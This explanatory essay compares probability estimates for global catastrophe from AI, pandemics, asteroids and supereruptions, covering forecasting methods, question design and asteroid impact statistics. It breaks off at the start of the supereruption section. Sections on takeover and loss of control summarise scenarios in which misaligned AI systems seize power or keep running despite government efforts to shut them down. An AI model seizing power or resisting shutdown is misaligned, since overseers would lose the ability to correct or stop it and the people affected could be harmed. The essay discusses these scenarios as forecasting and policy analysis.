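# Comparing the probability of AI catastrophe with pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes

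## What is being compared and why the numbers differ in kind

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Forecasters commonly set the threshold at the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Human extinction is a separate outcome and much harder to cause. Pandemics, asteroid impacts and supereruptions (the largest volcanic eruptions) are the classic possible causes of a catastrophe. Artificial intelligence is a newer one. People could use it to design biological weapons, or they could lose control of a highly capable system.

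Researchers and legislators have several times put these hazards on a single list, but the probabilities come from different kinds of evidence. Astronomers count craters and track asteroids, and geologists date layers of volcanic ash. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophe, so the estimates come from asking people what they think. Pandemics lie in between, because there are centuries of recorded outbreaks but very little evidence of what a deliberately engineered pathogen might do.

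The AI figures were publicly disputed in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly backed Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger wrote, adding a personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. The estimate appeared in headlines such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Hubinger had also called the current risk low.

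The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity in the next century at 1 in a million, according to *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, an essay by a data scientist. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1 in 10 million per decade, a million times smaller than Hubinger's figure. Estimates of supereruption risk are also usually one in many thousands or millions. AI may really be a million times likelier than an asteroid to wipe out humanity in the next ten years, but it is hard to say what that ratio measures, because it divides a personal conviction by an estimate built largely on physical records.

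Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called Hubinger's figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasted it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on a century of aviation safety data. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, reviewed the numbers that insiders have given for p(doom), their shorthand for "probability of doom". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 10% to 25%; Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, 5% to 50%; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, 70%. Hubinger once gave about 80% for "existential risk from AI", which usually covers more than extinction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the chance is above zero but has never known what exact number to put on it.

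Even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped found the field, is unsure how likely AI catastrophe is. He told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but also that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes the second remark with approval. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-October Hinton was responding to an attack on these predictions by Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

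Some of the dispute was about motive. Sceptics suspected marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, but that has little bearing on whether the 10% estimate is sound. More relevantly, Axios remarked that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Boeing's head of safety could base that estimate on crash records, but there are no comparable records for AI catastrophe.

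### Two kinds of probability

One kind of probability comes from counting. If you throw a fair die 6,000 times, about 1,000 throws will show a three, so the chance of a three is 1 in 6. The same reasoning works for any hazard with a long enough record. Suppose geologists found traces of ten eruptions of a certain size from the last million years. The average time between them, or return period, would be 100,000 years, and the chance of one next year would be about 1 in 100,000. Others could check the figure by recounting the eruptions. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) calls this the frequentist or objective notion of probability. The figure holds only for the conditions under which the events were counted.

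The other kind of probability is a degree of belief. If a woman is 90% sure that she locked her front door, the 90% measures what she knows, not how often doors are locked in the long run. It should change when she learns more. Under Bayes' theorem, her new odds equal her old odds multiplied by the ratio of how probable the new evidence is under each possibility. Her odds start at 9 to 1 that she locked the door. Suppose a neighbour then calls to say the door is ajar, and this report is 20 times more probable if she forgot to lock it than if she locked it. Her odds become 9 to 20, and her confidence drops to about 31%.

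Bayes' theorem does not supply the 90% that the woman on the train began with. Rowe and Beard make the same point about existential risk. With no earlier information there is nothing to update, so the first number has to come from somewhere else. The woman can at least draw on years of locking doors. For extinction by AI, both the starting number and the weight of each new piece of evidence are matters of judgement, which is how well-informed people reach estimates as different as 5% and 70%.

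Both kinds of probability can be written as percentages because they follow the same arithmetic. They run from 0 to 1, the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up, and either kind can be used to calculate expected losses. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected saving would be over eight million lives, or a thousandth of everyone alive. An insurer does the same calculation for house fires, but has records of past fires to supply the inputs. Gowers, a mathematician, says he is far too uncertain about the whole subject to argue for any particular position on it.

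*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, written by a data scientist, recommends treating probabilities that express belief as a ranking, which shows which outcomes are more likely and little else. This is too weak as an account of Bayesian probability, because a ranking can't be multiplied by eight billion lives to estimate expected deaths. But it seems about right as a judgement of how far readers can rely on the published extinction figures.

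The two kinds of number also don't divide neatly between natural hazards and AI. No impact has ever wiped out humanity, so no record links a given size of asteroid to extinction, and Rowe and Beard note that any estimate of that link has to be partly subjective. They cite a figure of 1 in 10 million per year for an extinction-level impact, or 1 in 100,000 per century. Ord puts the risk for the century at 1 in a million, and Jean-Marc Salotti, a French scientist who worked from the history of impacts on the Moon, puts it at 1 in 300 million. The highest of these estimates is 3,000 times the lowest, though all concern the same class of object. A good part of the gap comes from disagreement about how large an impact people could survive, which can't be resolved by counting craters.

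### Asking experts and checking their answers

When there is no record to estimate a probability from, the estimate has to come from people who know the subject. Obtaining probabilities from them is called elicitation, and structured elicitation does this by a fixed, documented procedure. For example, a couple buying an old house might ask a surveyor for the chance that the roof lasts another ten winters. To do it in a structured way, they would ask several surveyors the same question in the same words, show each the same photographs, and collect written answers before the surveyors talked to one another. This doesn't guarantee a good answer, but it lets other people see how the couple got it.

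Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster announces a 10% chance of rain on 200 different days, it should rain on about 20 of them. If it rains on 60, listeners should read that forecaster's "10%" as 30%. People can therefore check probabilities given for single days, provided the forecaster gives many of them. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average every day will be well calibrated but will not help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Checking calibration is impractical for tiny probabilities, because testing a "1 in a million" would take millions of forecasts.

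Extinction offers no such series, so organisers of elicitations use calibration questions, also called seed questions, whose answers they already know or soon will. How well a respondent answers these suggests how far to trust that respondent on the target question, the one whose answer the organisers want but cannot look up. The test assumes that skill carries over from the calibration questions to the target question, and it is a poor guide if the target turns out to be a different kind of question.

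Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one. When people at a village fair guess the number of sweets in a jar, the average is often closer to the true number than most of the individual guesses. Shendruk rejects pooling for extinction probabilities, saying that it only turns many baseless numbers into a single baseless number. She is right if the guesses contain no information. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions but not errors that everyone shares, so it helps when people can see the jar but not when they are guessing about a jar in another room. Calibration questions are one way to get evidence about which of these situations a panel of AI experts is in.

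Forecasting doesn't work on vague questions. Harford describes the remedy of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring expert predictions, as tying the forecast to an objective measure, then setting a deadline and waiting. The deadline can quickly get lost. In the September quarrel, Shendruk quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" exactly, but changed it to "by 2030" a few lines later. Waiting is also little use when the event is everyone's death. Tetlock is now part of a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters give probabilities for AI-caused disasters of different sizes, from a thousand deaths up to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe whether the smaller disasters happen and might learn something from them about the larger ones.

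Harford reports that those forecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe of the largest size, the death of a tenth of humanity, at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They give 8.5% by 2050 for a catastrophe of that size from any cause. These figures contradict Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for the death of all humans by 2036, because the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 must be at least as likely. The estimates can be compared this way only because each specifies an event and a date.

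### The early lists

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made one of the first lists with numbers. At a conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008 they passed round an informal questionnaire asking participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers, some of which were these:

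| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The median estimate for extinction from all causes was 19%. AI and natural pandemics had the same median for a billion deaths, 5%, but their medians for extinction differed by a factor of 100. That difference comes entirely from what participants believed would happen after a billion people had died, and there were no data on that for either hazard. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results with a grain of salt. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and leaving out zeros pushes a median up.

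All the figures in the 2008 survey at least came from the same people by the same method. But the questionnaire left out asteroids and supervolcanoes, so almost nothing on its list could be checked against a physical record. Some participants did write in asteroid and comet impacts.

Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* includes natural hazards in its table of the chances of existential catastrophe over the next century, meaning extinction or any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Ord put the chance at 1 in a million for asteroids, 1 in 1,000 for climate change, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with human ones. The total was 1 in 6, more than half of it from AI. Ord offered these figures only as orders of magnitude. They look alike in the table, but the asteroid estimate relies mainly on astronomy and the AI estimate on one philosopher's informed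 judgement.

The United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence authorisation law, and the text is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", without specifying a number of deaths. Its examples of threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and "emerging technologies". The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254* on the bill had mentioned artificial intelligence by name, and the first assessment under the Act included AI as one of six hazards. Pielke (2024) summarised that assessment in *Global Existential Risks* soon after it came out.

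The U.S. Code provisions require the Secretary of Homeland Security to report every ten years on the total risk over the next 30 years, using expert estimates that separate the likelihood of an event from its consequences. The Secretary must give separate estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", and must explain any limits on the assessment. RAND (2024), the research organisation that wrote the first report, therefore gave likelihoods only where it found them feasible.

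Another option is to describe the probability in words instead of numbers. In October 2026 a study in *The Lancet* named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as threats that could end humanity this century, according to Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026). The likelihood of both "remains low", according to the text at the top of Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). A reader could take "low" to mean 1 in 10 or 1 in a million.

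How much it matters that a list mixes methods depends on what the list is for. Rowe and Beard note that a government choosing which hazard to tackle first may only need to rank them correctly, while one weighing the costs and benefits of a particular measure needs accurate probabilities. For raising awareness, rough agreement on an upper or lower bound can be enough. A list that mixes estimates from crater counts with estimates from people's beliefs may be adequate for raising awareness but badly unsuited to weighing costs and benefits. Even the ranking could be wrong if people asked about unfamiliar disasters tend to give figures far higher than any record would support.

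One way to make such a list compare risks rather than methods is to ask the same people about asteroids and AI, using the same form of question. If they put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 where astronomers estimate 1 in a million, much of their figure for AI may also come from the way people answer such questions. If their asteroid figure is close to the astronomers', their figure for AI should be taken more seriously, unless they looked the asteroid figure up.

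## Fixing the event, the period and the unit

Asking the same people about asteroids and AI only helps if the question means the same thing both times. "How likely is an AI catastrophe?" leaves open how many people have to die, by what date, and whether a plague designed with AI counts, so people fill in these details themselves. If one expert pictures 10 million deaths by 2040 and another pictures human extinction in 2300, their probabilities will differ even if they agree completely about AI.

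### Which outcome counts

Some definitions set a low threshold for catastrophe. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts estimated the chance of "catastrophic" harm, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing such harm within five years. Covid-19 exceeded both numerical thresholds, and Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial one. Several pandemics have killed more than a million people since 1900, so a threshold this low raises the probability of a pandemic catastrophe. The definition also includes AI harms that no asteroid could cause.

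A threshold of 10% of humanity, now more than 800 million people, is much harder to reach. The 1918 influenza fell short of it, though the Black Death may have passed it. Asteroids and eruptions probably reach it only if they are large enough to ruin harvests around the world. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so nearly 4% of the people alive today will die within five years even without a catastrophe. Unless the question counts only deaths caused by the hazard, a disaster that killed about 6% would meet the threshold.

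Raising the threshold from catastrophe to extinction lowers every estimate, but by very different amounts. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a 2022 tournament whose participants included superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The superforecasters' median probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100 were similar for AI (2.13%) and pandemics (1.8%), but their median for extinction was about 30 times higher for AI. The organisers asked about pandemics in a separate survey after the tournament, so the comparison is a little rough, but the 2008 survey at Oxford had shown the same pattern. A hostile AI system could in principle seek out people on remote islands, whom a virus would tend not to reach. Choosing extinction as the outcome therefore makes AI more likely to rank first among the risks.

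Researchers define even extinction differently. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report requested by Congress, notes that some define it as a population of zero and others as a population below 5,000. People also disagree about whether humanity would survive as minds uploaded to computers, a question that hardly arises with volcanoes.

Unrecoverable collapse lies between catastrophe and extinction in severity. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues defined it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as either a world economy below $1 trillion a year, about 1% of its size in 2022, or a population below 1 million. Either condition had to begin before 2100 and last for at least a million years. This definition could describe the aftermath of a very large asteroid impact. It fits AI badly, because an economy that AI systems ran for their own purposes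 might grow enormously after people had lost all influence over it.

### Takeovers that people survive

A death threshold has a similar problem. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers what would happen if misaligned AI systems, ones that go badly against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power. The author guesses that, on average, about half of everyone alive would die, with around a 25% chance of extinction. The systems' industrial expansion would kill everyone by default, but sparing people would probably take less than a billionth of the resources available in the long run, so even a slight motive to do so might be enough. The author thinks the systems are about 85% likely to have such a motive. One reader replied that the likelihood was no more than 10% to 15%, which would make extinction far more probable.

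The average toll of one half doesn't determine how often the toll would pass 10%. The author expects about 35% of people to die on average in takeovers that humanity survives. If the toll in those takeovers were always 35%, every takeover would count as a catastrophe. But the average would be the same if some of those tolls were near 100% and the rest just below 10%, and then only about 46% of takeovers would count. On one person's guesses, then, a death threshold could miss anywhere from none of the takeovers to more than half. It could also miss slow ones, because the author's definition of extinction allows 300 years for everyone to die, while forecasters usually allow five years for the deaths in a catastrophe.

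People who survived an AI takeover would still have lost control of their future, which is what many of those worried about AI mean by catastrophe. That loss is hard to define in a forecasting question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. The other three hazards can't cause a takeover, so they have no matching probability to compare. The practical solution is to rank all four hazards by deaths and give the probability of a survivable takeover next to the AI figure, outside the ranking.

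### The period and the rate

Every outcome needs a deadline, because without one the probability of extinction is 100%. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects extinction as a definition of existential catastrophe partly because humanity will inevitably die out at some point.

For natural hazards, there is a standard formula for turning a return period into a probability:

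P = 1 − exp(−T/R)

Here T is the length of the period in years, R is the return period, and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The formula comes from dividing the T years into n short slices. The chance of an event in any one slice is about T/(nR), so the chance of no event in any of them is (1 − T/(nR))ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−T/R). Subtracting that limit from 1 gives the chance of at least one event.

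There are 74 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100. For a 1-in-10,000-year event, T/R is 0.0074, and P = 1 − exp(−0.0074) = 0.00737, or about 0.74%. Dividing 74 by 10,000 gives almost the same answer, and this shortcut works whenever the period is much shorter than the return period. For a 1-in-100-year event, the shortcut would give 74%, but the correct figure is 52%.

Solving the formula for the return period gives R = −T / ln(1 − P), where ln is the natural logarithm. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade then converts to a return period of 95 years. Because extinction can happen only once, a rate per year makes more sense for AI.

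This assumes that the rate is constant and that one event doesn't affect the chance of another. That is reasonable for asteroids, because the supply of objects near Earth barely changes in a century and a hit in 2040 would not affect the chance of another in 2090. Willis and colleagues expect the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay constant or fall over the next decade. For AI, they found the uncertainties too large to say with confidence how much the risk is changing.

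AI systems change from year to year, so the annual risk might jump when they reach some new ability, then fall if people learn to control them. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament didn't assume a constant rate. Their median probabilities of an AI catastrophe were 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. That is roughly 0.001% per year up to 2030, 0.036% per year for the next two decades and 0.028% per year for the rest of the century. Spreading the 2100 figure evenly across the years would put the risk by 2030 at about 0.2%, some twenty times the forecasters' median for that date.

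So organisers should ask for the cumulative probability at several dates and report a rate for each interval between them. The formula needs only a small change. If the rate is λ₁ for the first T₁ years, λ₂ for the next T₂ years and so on, then

P = 1 − exp(−(λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂ + …))

With a single constant rate of 1/R, this is the original formula again.

The choice of period can also make two camps look further apart or closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues asked people worried about AI and people sceptical of the risk how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The medians were 20% and 0.12%, respectively. When the same people considered a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. The worried group concentrated its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the millennium. Because the second question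 changed both the outcome and the period, it is impossible to tell how much each change narrowed the gap.

### The event and its consequences

A probability of catastrophe is easier to examine as a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(hazard event) × P(catastrophe, given the event)

The last term is the consequence probability. If the 1-in-10,000-year event were an eruption with a 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, the risk over 74 years would be 0.74% × 10%, or 0.074%. The equation holds only if the event includes every way the catastrophe could happen. If the event is a collision with an object more than 1 km across, the risk of catastrophe from smaller objects must be added separately.

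For natural hazards, one factor in this split comes mostly from counting and the other mostly from judgement. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide the path to extinction further, into origin, scaling and endgame. One of their examples is a terrorist group that releases an engineered virus. Prevention might stop the release, response might contain the outbreak, and resilience, such as isolated communities with stored food, might leave survivors. A forecaster can estimate the probability that each defence fails, provided that each estimate after the first assumes the earlier defences have failed.

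For AI misuse, the hazard event has a fairly natural definition. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as the hazard, the release of such an agent as the event, and mass injury and death as the consequence. A release has a date and a place, much as an asteroid impact does.

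Loss of control is harder to fix as an event because its definitions vary so much. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes a US Senate bill whose definition includes any AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that already happens every day, so the probability of the event would be 100% and the estimate would depend entirely on the minute probability that the event leads to catastrophe. At the other extreme, the paper describes "strict" loss of control as maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the outcome. That can't serve as the event either, because the definition already includes the consequence.

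*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets out two widely used definitions that fall between these extremes. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if they might later recover it. A forecaster using the European definition should give the event a higher probability and the consequence a lower one.

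Some versions of AI catastrophe have no clear beginning, so nobody could name the day on which they became hazard events. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a passive kind of loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or because competitors are doing the same. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree and quotes a policy practitioner who called it "poorly defined to date".

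The event must be something outsiders could observe and date, and its definition should not mention deaths. One candidate is that AI systems keep running for 30 days despite a government's efforts to shut them down. This would not cover passive loss of control, or misuse by people who remain in charge, so those routes would need their own terms. A consistent forecaster's final answer doesn't depend on the definition, because a broader event is more likely to happen but less likely to lead to catastrophe. Organisers can test for consistency by asking a forecaster to split the estimate in two different ways. If the two final answers differ by a factor of ten, the forecaster probably hasn't thought about the parts.

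### Disasters with two causes

AI can make an existing danger worse without being a separate danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) gives the example of cyberattacks, where AI tools reduce the time, cost and expertise needed by attackers who already had malicious intent. An AI-designed pandemic is a similar case, and researchers classify it differently. Chin's example counts an AI-assisted biological attack as an AI risk. Willis and colleagues put synthetic biology under pandemics, but they also list the worsening of pandemics among the most significant consequences of AI. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters named bioweapons as one way that AI might cause a catastrophe, although a separate question covered engineered pathogens.

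Suppose the probabilities of a catastrophe this century are as follows, and that no two of these things happen together:

| Route to catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|
| Pandemic without essential help from AI | 2% |
| Pandemic that would not have happened without AI | 1% |
| AI by any other route | 2% |

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe from a pandemic, AI or both is 5%. Pandemic specialists who count every pandemic will report 3%, and AI specialists who count everything that depends on AI will also report 3%. Both figures are correct, but adding them gives 6%, which is a fifth too high because both groups counted the 1% for pandemics that depend on AI. The general rule is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), and subtracting the shared 1% here gives 5%.

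Listing AI-enabled pandemics on a separate line avoids counting them twice. Readers can add that line to the AI line to get the full risk from AI, or to the pandemic line to get the full risk from pandemics. A pandemic should go on the separate line only if it would not have happened without AI. A looser test, such as whether anyone used AI along the way, would soon include nearly every engineered pathogen, since most biologists will probably be using AI for something. Even the stricter test counts only the harm from AI. If AI also speeds up vaccines, the benefit will lower the figure for other pandemics but won't appear on the AI line.

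One catastrophe can also make a later one less likely. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone by 2040 should give a low probability to an asteroid catastrophe in 2080, because humanity would probably already be extinct. That answer is logical, but comparing it with astronomers' estimates wouldn't show how well the person judges asteroid risk. The simplest remedy is to ask about each hazard assuming that none of the others has caused a catastrophe first. The probability of a catastrophe from any cause then needs a separate question, which the 2022 tournament included.

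### What forecasters should assume

In the MIT study, the figure of 18 risks out of 24 was for "business as usual", in which governments and companies add no new precautions specific to AI. When the experts changed that one assumption and supposed that people would take practical, cost-effective precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%.

The speed of AI progress matters as much. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. If nearly all the risk came through such systems, the two figures would imply only about a 22% chance that they arrive by 2070. The calculation is rough because a group's medians don't have to be consistent with each other, as one person's answers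 should be. Still, a reader who thinks such systems are almost certain to arrive by then has reason to consider the 1% figure.

The assumptions have to match across hazards. It would be unfair to assume that nobody tries to deflect an asteroid but that AI companies adopt every available safeguard. For the main comparison, forecasters should account for the precautions and progress they expect, since any catastrophe would happen under those conditions. Organisers can then repeat the questions under fixed scenarios to find out how much of a disagreement about AI comes from different expectations about politics or timing.

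### A question for all four hazards

The following question applies these choices to pandemics, asteroids, supereruptions and AI. Organisers could also ask about extinction by replacing the 10% threshold with a fall in world population to below 5,000.

> What is the probability that each of the five causes below will produce a global catastrophe by the end of 2036, by the end of 2050 and by the end of 2100? The causes are (1) the impact of an asteroid or comet; (2) a volcanic eruption; (3) a pandemic, natural or engineered, that would have happened without AI; (4) a pandemic that would not have happened without AI; and (5) any other event that would not have happened without AI, whether people misused AI or lost control of it. A cause produces a global catastrophe if, within some five-year period between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2100, it kills more than 10% of the people alive when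 the five years began. Include deaths from any famine, disease or violence that it sets off, but leave out deaths that would have happened anyway. For each cause, suppose that none of the others has produced a global catastrophe first. Allow for the precautions you expect people to take and the speed at which you expect AI to develop.

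## How asteroid, supereruption and pandemic probabilities are obtained

Published rates exist for asteroid impacts, eruptions and natural pandemics, and researchers estimate them in broadly the same way. They collect a record, correct it for whatever observers missed, fit a curve that relates the size of an event to its frequency, and read off the rate for the size they care about. The records vary greatly in quality, and none shows what a very large impact or eruption would do to the world's present population.

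### Asteroids

Astronomers don't have to wait for impacts to estimate how often they happen. They can count the objects whose orbits pass close to Earth's and calculate how often one of them should hit. A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet that comes within 1.3 times Earth's average distance from the Sun. Most telescopes record only its brightness, which astronomers convert to a diameter with a standard formula:

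D = (1329 km / √p) × 10^(−H/5)

Here p is the albedo, the share of sunlight the surface reflects, and H is the absolute magnitude, a measure of intrinsic brightness that is lower for brighter objects. At H = 17.75, an asteroid with an albedo of 0.14 is 1 km across, while a very dark one with an albedo of 0.03 would be 2.2 km across and have about ten times the mass. A count based on brightness alone can therefore put many asteroids in the wrong size class.

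In *NEOMOD 3*, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024) corrected for this and for undetected asteroids. They mainly used data on more than 15,000 near-Earth objects that the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona detected between 2013 and 2022. They simulated asteroids on every kind of orbit and calculated what share of each kind the survey would have found. If the survey would have found 80% of one kind and it found 40, there are probably about 50 of that kind. For the albedos, they used 428 objects observed by WISE, an infrared space telescope. Dark asteroids absorb more sunlight and give off more heat, so an infrared telescope is much less likely to miss them than a visible-light one. They estimated that there are 830 ± 60 near-Earth objects more than 1 km across and 20,000 ± 2,000 more than 140 m across.

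A typical kilometre-sized object in this population has roughly a 1 in 500 million chance of hitting Earth in a given year. Multiplying by 830 gives about 1 in 600,000 per year for the whole group. The same calculation for other sizes gives the size-frequency curve, some points of which are these:

| Diameter of at least | Average time between impacts |
|---|---|
| 10 m | about 40 years |
| 140 m | 19,000 to 24,000 years |
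| 1 km | 570,000 to 660,000 years |
| 5 km | about 33 million years |

Only the first line can be compared with observed impacts, and it doesn't match them. Observations of fireballs suggest that a 10 m object arrives about once every ten years, four times as often as in the model. Nesvorný and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the albedos of small asteroids, which they had to extrapolate because WISE observed so few objects under 100 m. Kilometre-sized asteroids don't have this problem, since WISE observed many of them.

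*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) lists eight estimates, made between 1941 and 2025, of the annual probability that an object over 140 m hits Earth. They range from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000, and two of the more recent ones agree on 1 in 25,000. The newest comes from a simulation of 5 million objects over 150 years, in which three hit Earth, giving a probability of about 1 in 11,000 per year. One hit more or fewer would have changed that to 1 in 8,000 or 1 in 17,000, so it doesn't seriously contradict the other estimates. Nugent and colleagues conclude that undiscovered asteroids probably have similar orbits to those already catalogued.

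The catalogue of near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km is nearly complete. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 discovered and estimates that 50 remain to be found, which would make the catalogue about 95% complete. *The Aegis Orbit Determination and Impact Monitoring System* (Fenucci, Faggioli and colleagues, 2024) puts completeness at 87% to 95%, and *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024), which uses a different set of telescopes, puts it at 88%. NASA's count can exceed the total of 830 estimated by Nesvorný and colleagues because most catalogued sizes are inferred from brightness, and astronomers keep revising the brightness values. Between October 2022 and March 2023, such revisions removed 49 objects from the class that roughly corresponds to 1 km and above.

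Survey completeness matters because the near-term risk comes almost entirely from undiscovered objects. Nugent and colleagues note that no known near-Earth object has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth. If 5% to 13% of near-Earth objects over 1 km are undiscovered, and these are as likely to hit as the rest, the impact rate falls from 1 in 600,000 per year to between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 12 million. The higher rate describes impacts over geological time, so the lower one is more appropriate for forecasting this century, with a little added for comets that take 200 years or more to orbit the Sun, which astronomers don't count as near-Earth objects.

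### The case of 2024 YR4

Astronomers estimate the probability that a particular asteroid will hit Earth by calculating its possible orbits. Aegis, the European Space Agency's system, first finds the orbit that best fits the asteroid's observed positions, giving more weight to more precise observations. Every observation contains some error, so many slightly different orbits fit almost as well. The impact probability is roughly the share of these orbits that hit Earth, with better-fitting orbits counting for more. Fenucci and colleagues say that Aegis covers the next 100 years, and that NASA and an Italian service called NEODyS run independent systems.

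Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, big enough to severely damage one region but far too small to cause a global catastrophe. Some of its possible orbits hit Earth on 22 December 2032. By the end of January the International Asteroid Warning Network had told astronomers that the chance of impact was above 1%, according to Michigan Public (2025). NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the figure rose to 2.3%, then to 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day, to 0.28% after another night of observations, and soon to 0.004%. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) reports that the agency's own estimate peaked at 2.8% and was down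 to 0.001% by 25 February.

A simplified example shows why the probability rises. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line a million kilometres long, with Earth somewhere on it. Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so it covers 1.3% of the line. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and Earth is still on it, Earth covers 3.2%. The following week, more observations shorten the line again. Earth is no longer on it, and the probability drops to almost nothing.

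Before the peak, Paul Chodas, who directs NASA's centre for near-Earth objects, had told reporters that the probability would probably go up and then at some point fall quickly to zero. A probability can be correct today and still be likely to rise, as long as the less likely fall is large enough to balance the rise. For example, if the figure today is 2%, and tomorrow's observations have an 80% chance of raising it to 2.5% and a 20% chance of cutting it to zero, the average of tomorrow's possible figures, weighted by their chances, is still 2%.

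The later fall in the probability doesn't show that 3.1% was wrong, because about 97 in 100 asteroids with that probability ought to miss. The asteroid was already on an orbit that would either hit or miss, so the 3.1% was a degree of belief, much like the AI probabilities. For asteroids, though, people with the same observations and error estimates get nearly the same answer, and new observations soon show whether the asteroid will hit. Astronomers still gave this one a 4% chance of hitting the Moon until February 2026, when they observed it with the James Webb Space Telescope and ruled out a lunar impact, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

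### Supereruptions

Volcanologists have no catalogue of eruptions that are on their way, so they have to count the deposits of old ones. They measure the size of an eruption by its magnitude:

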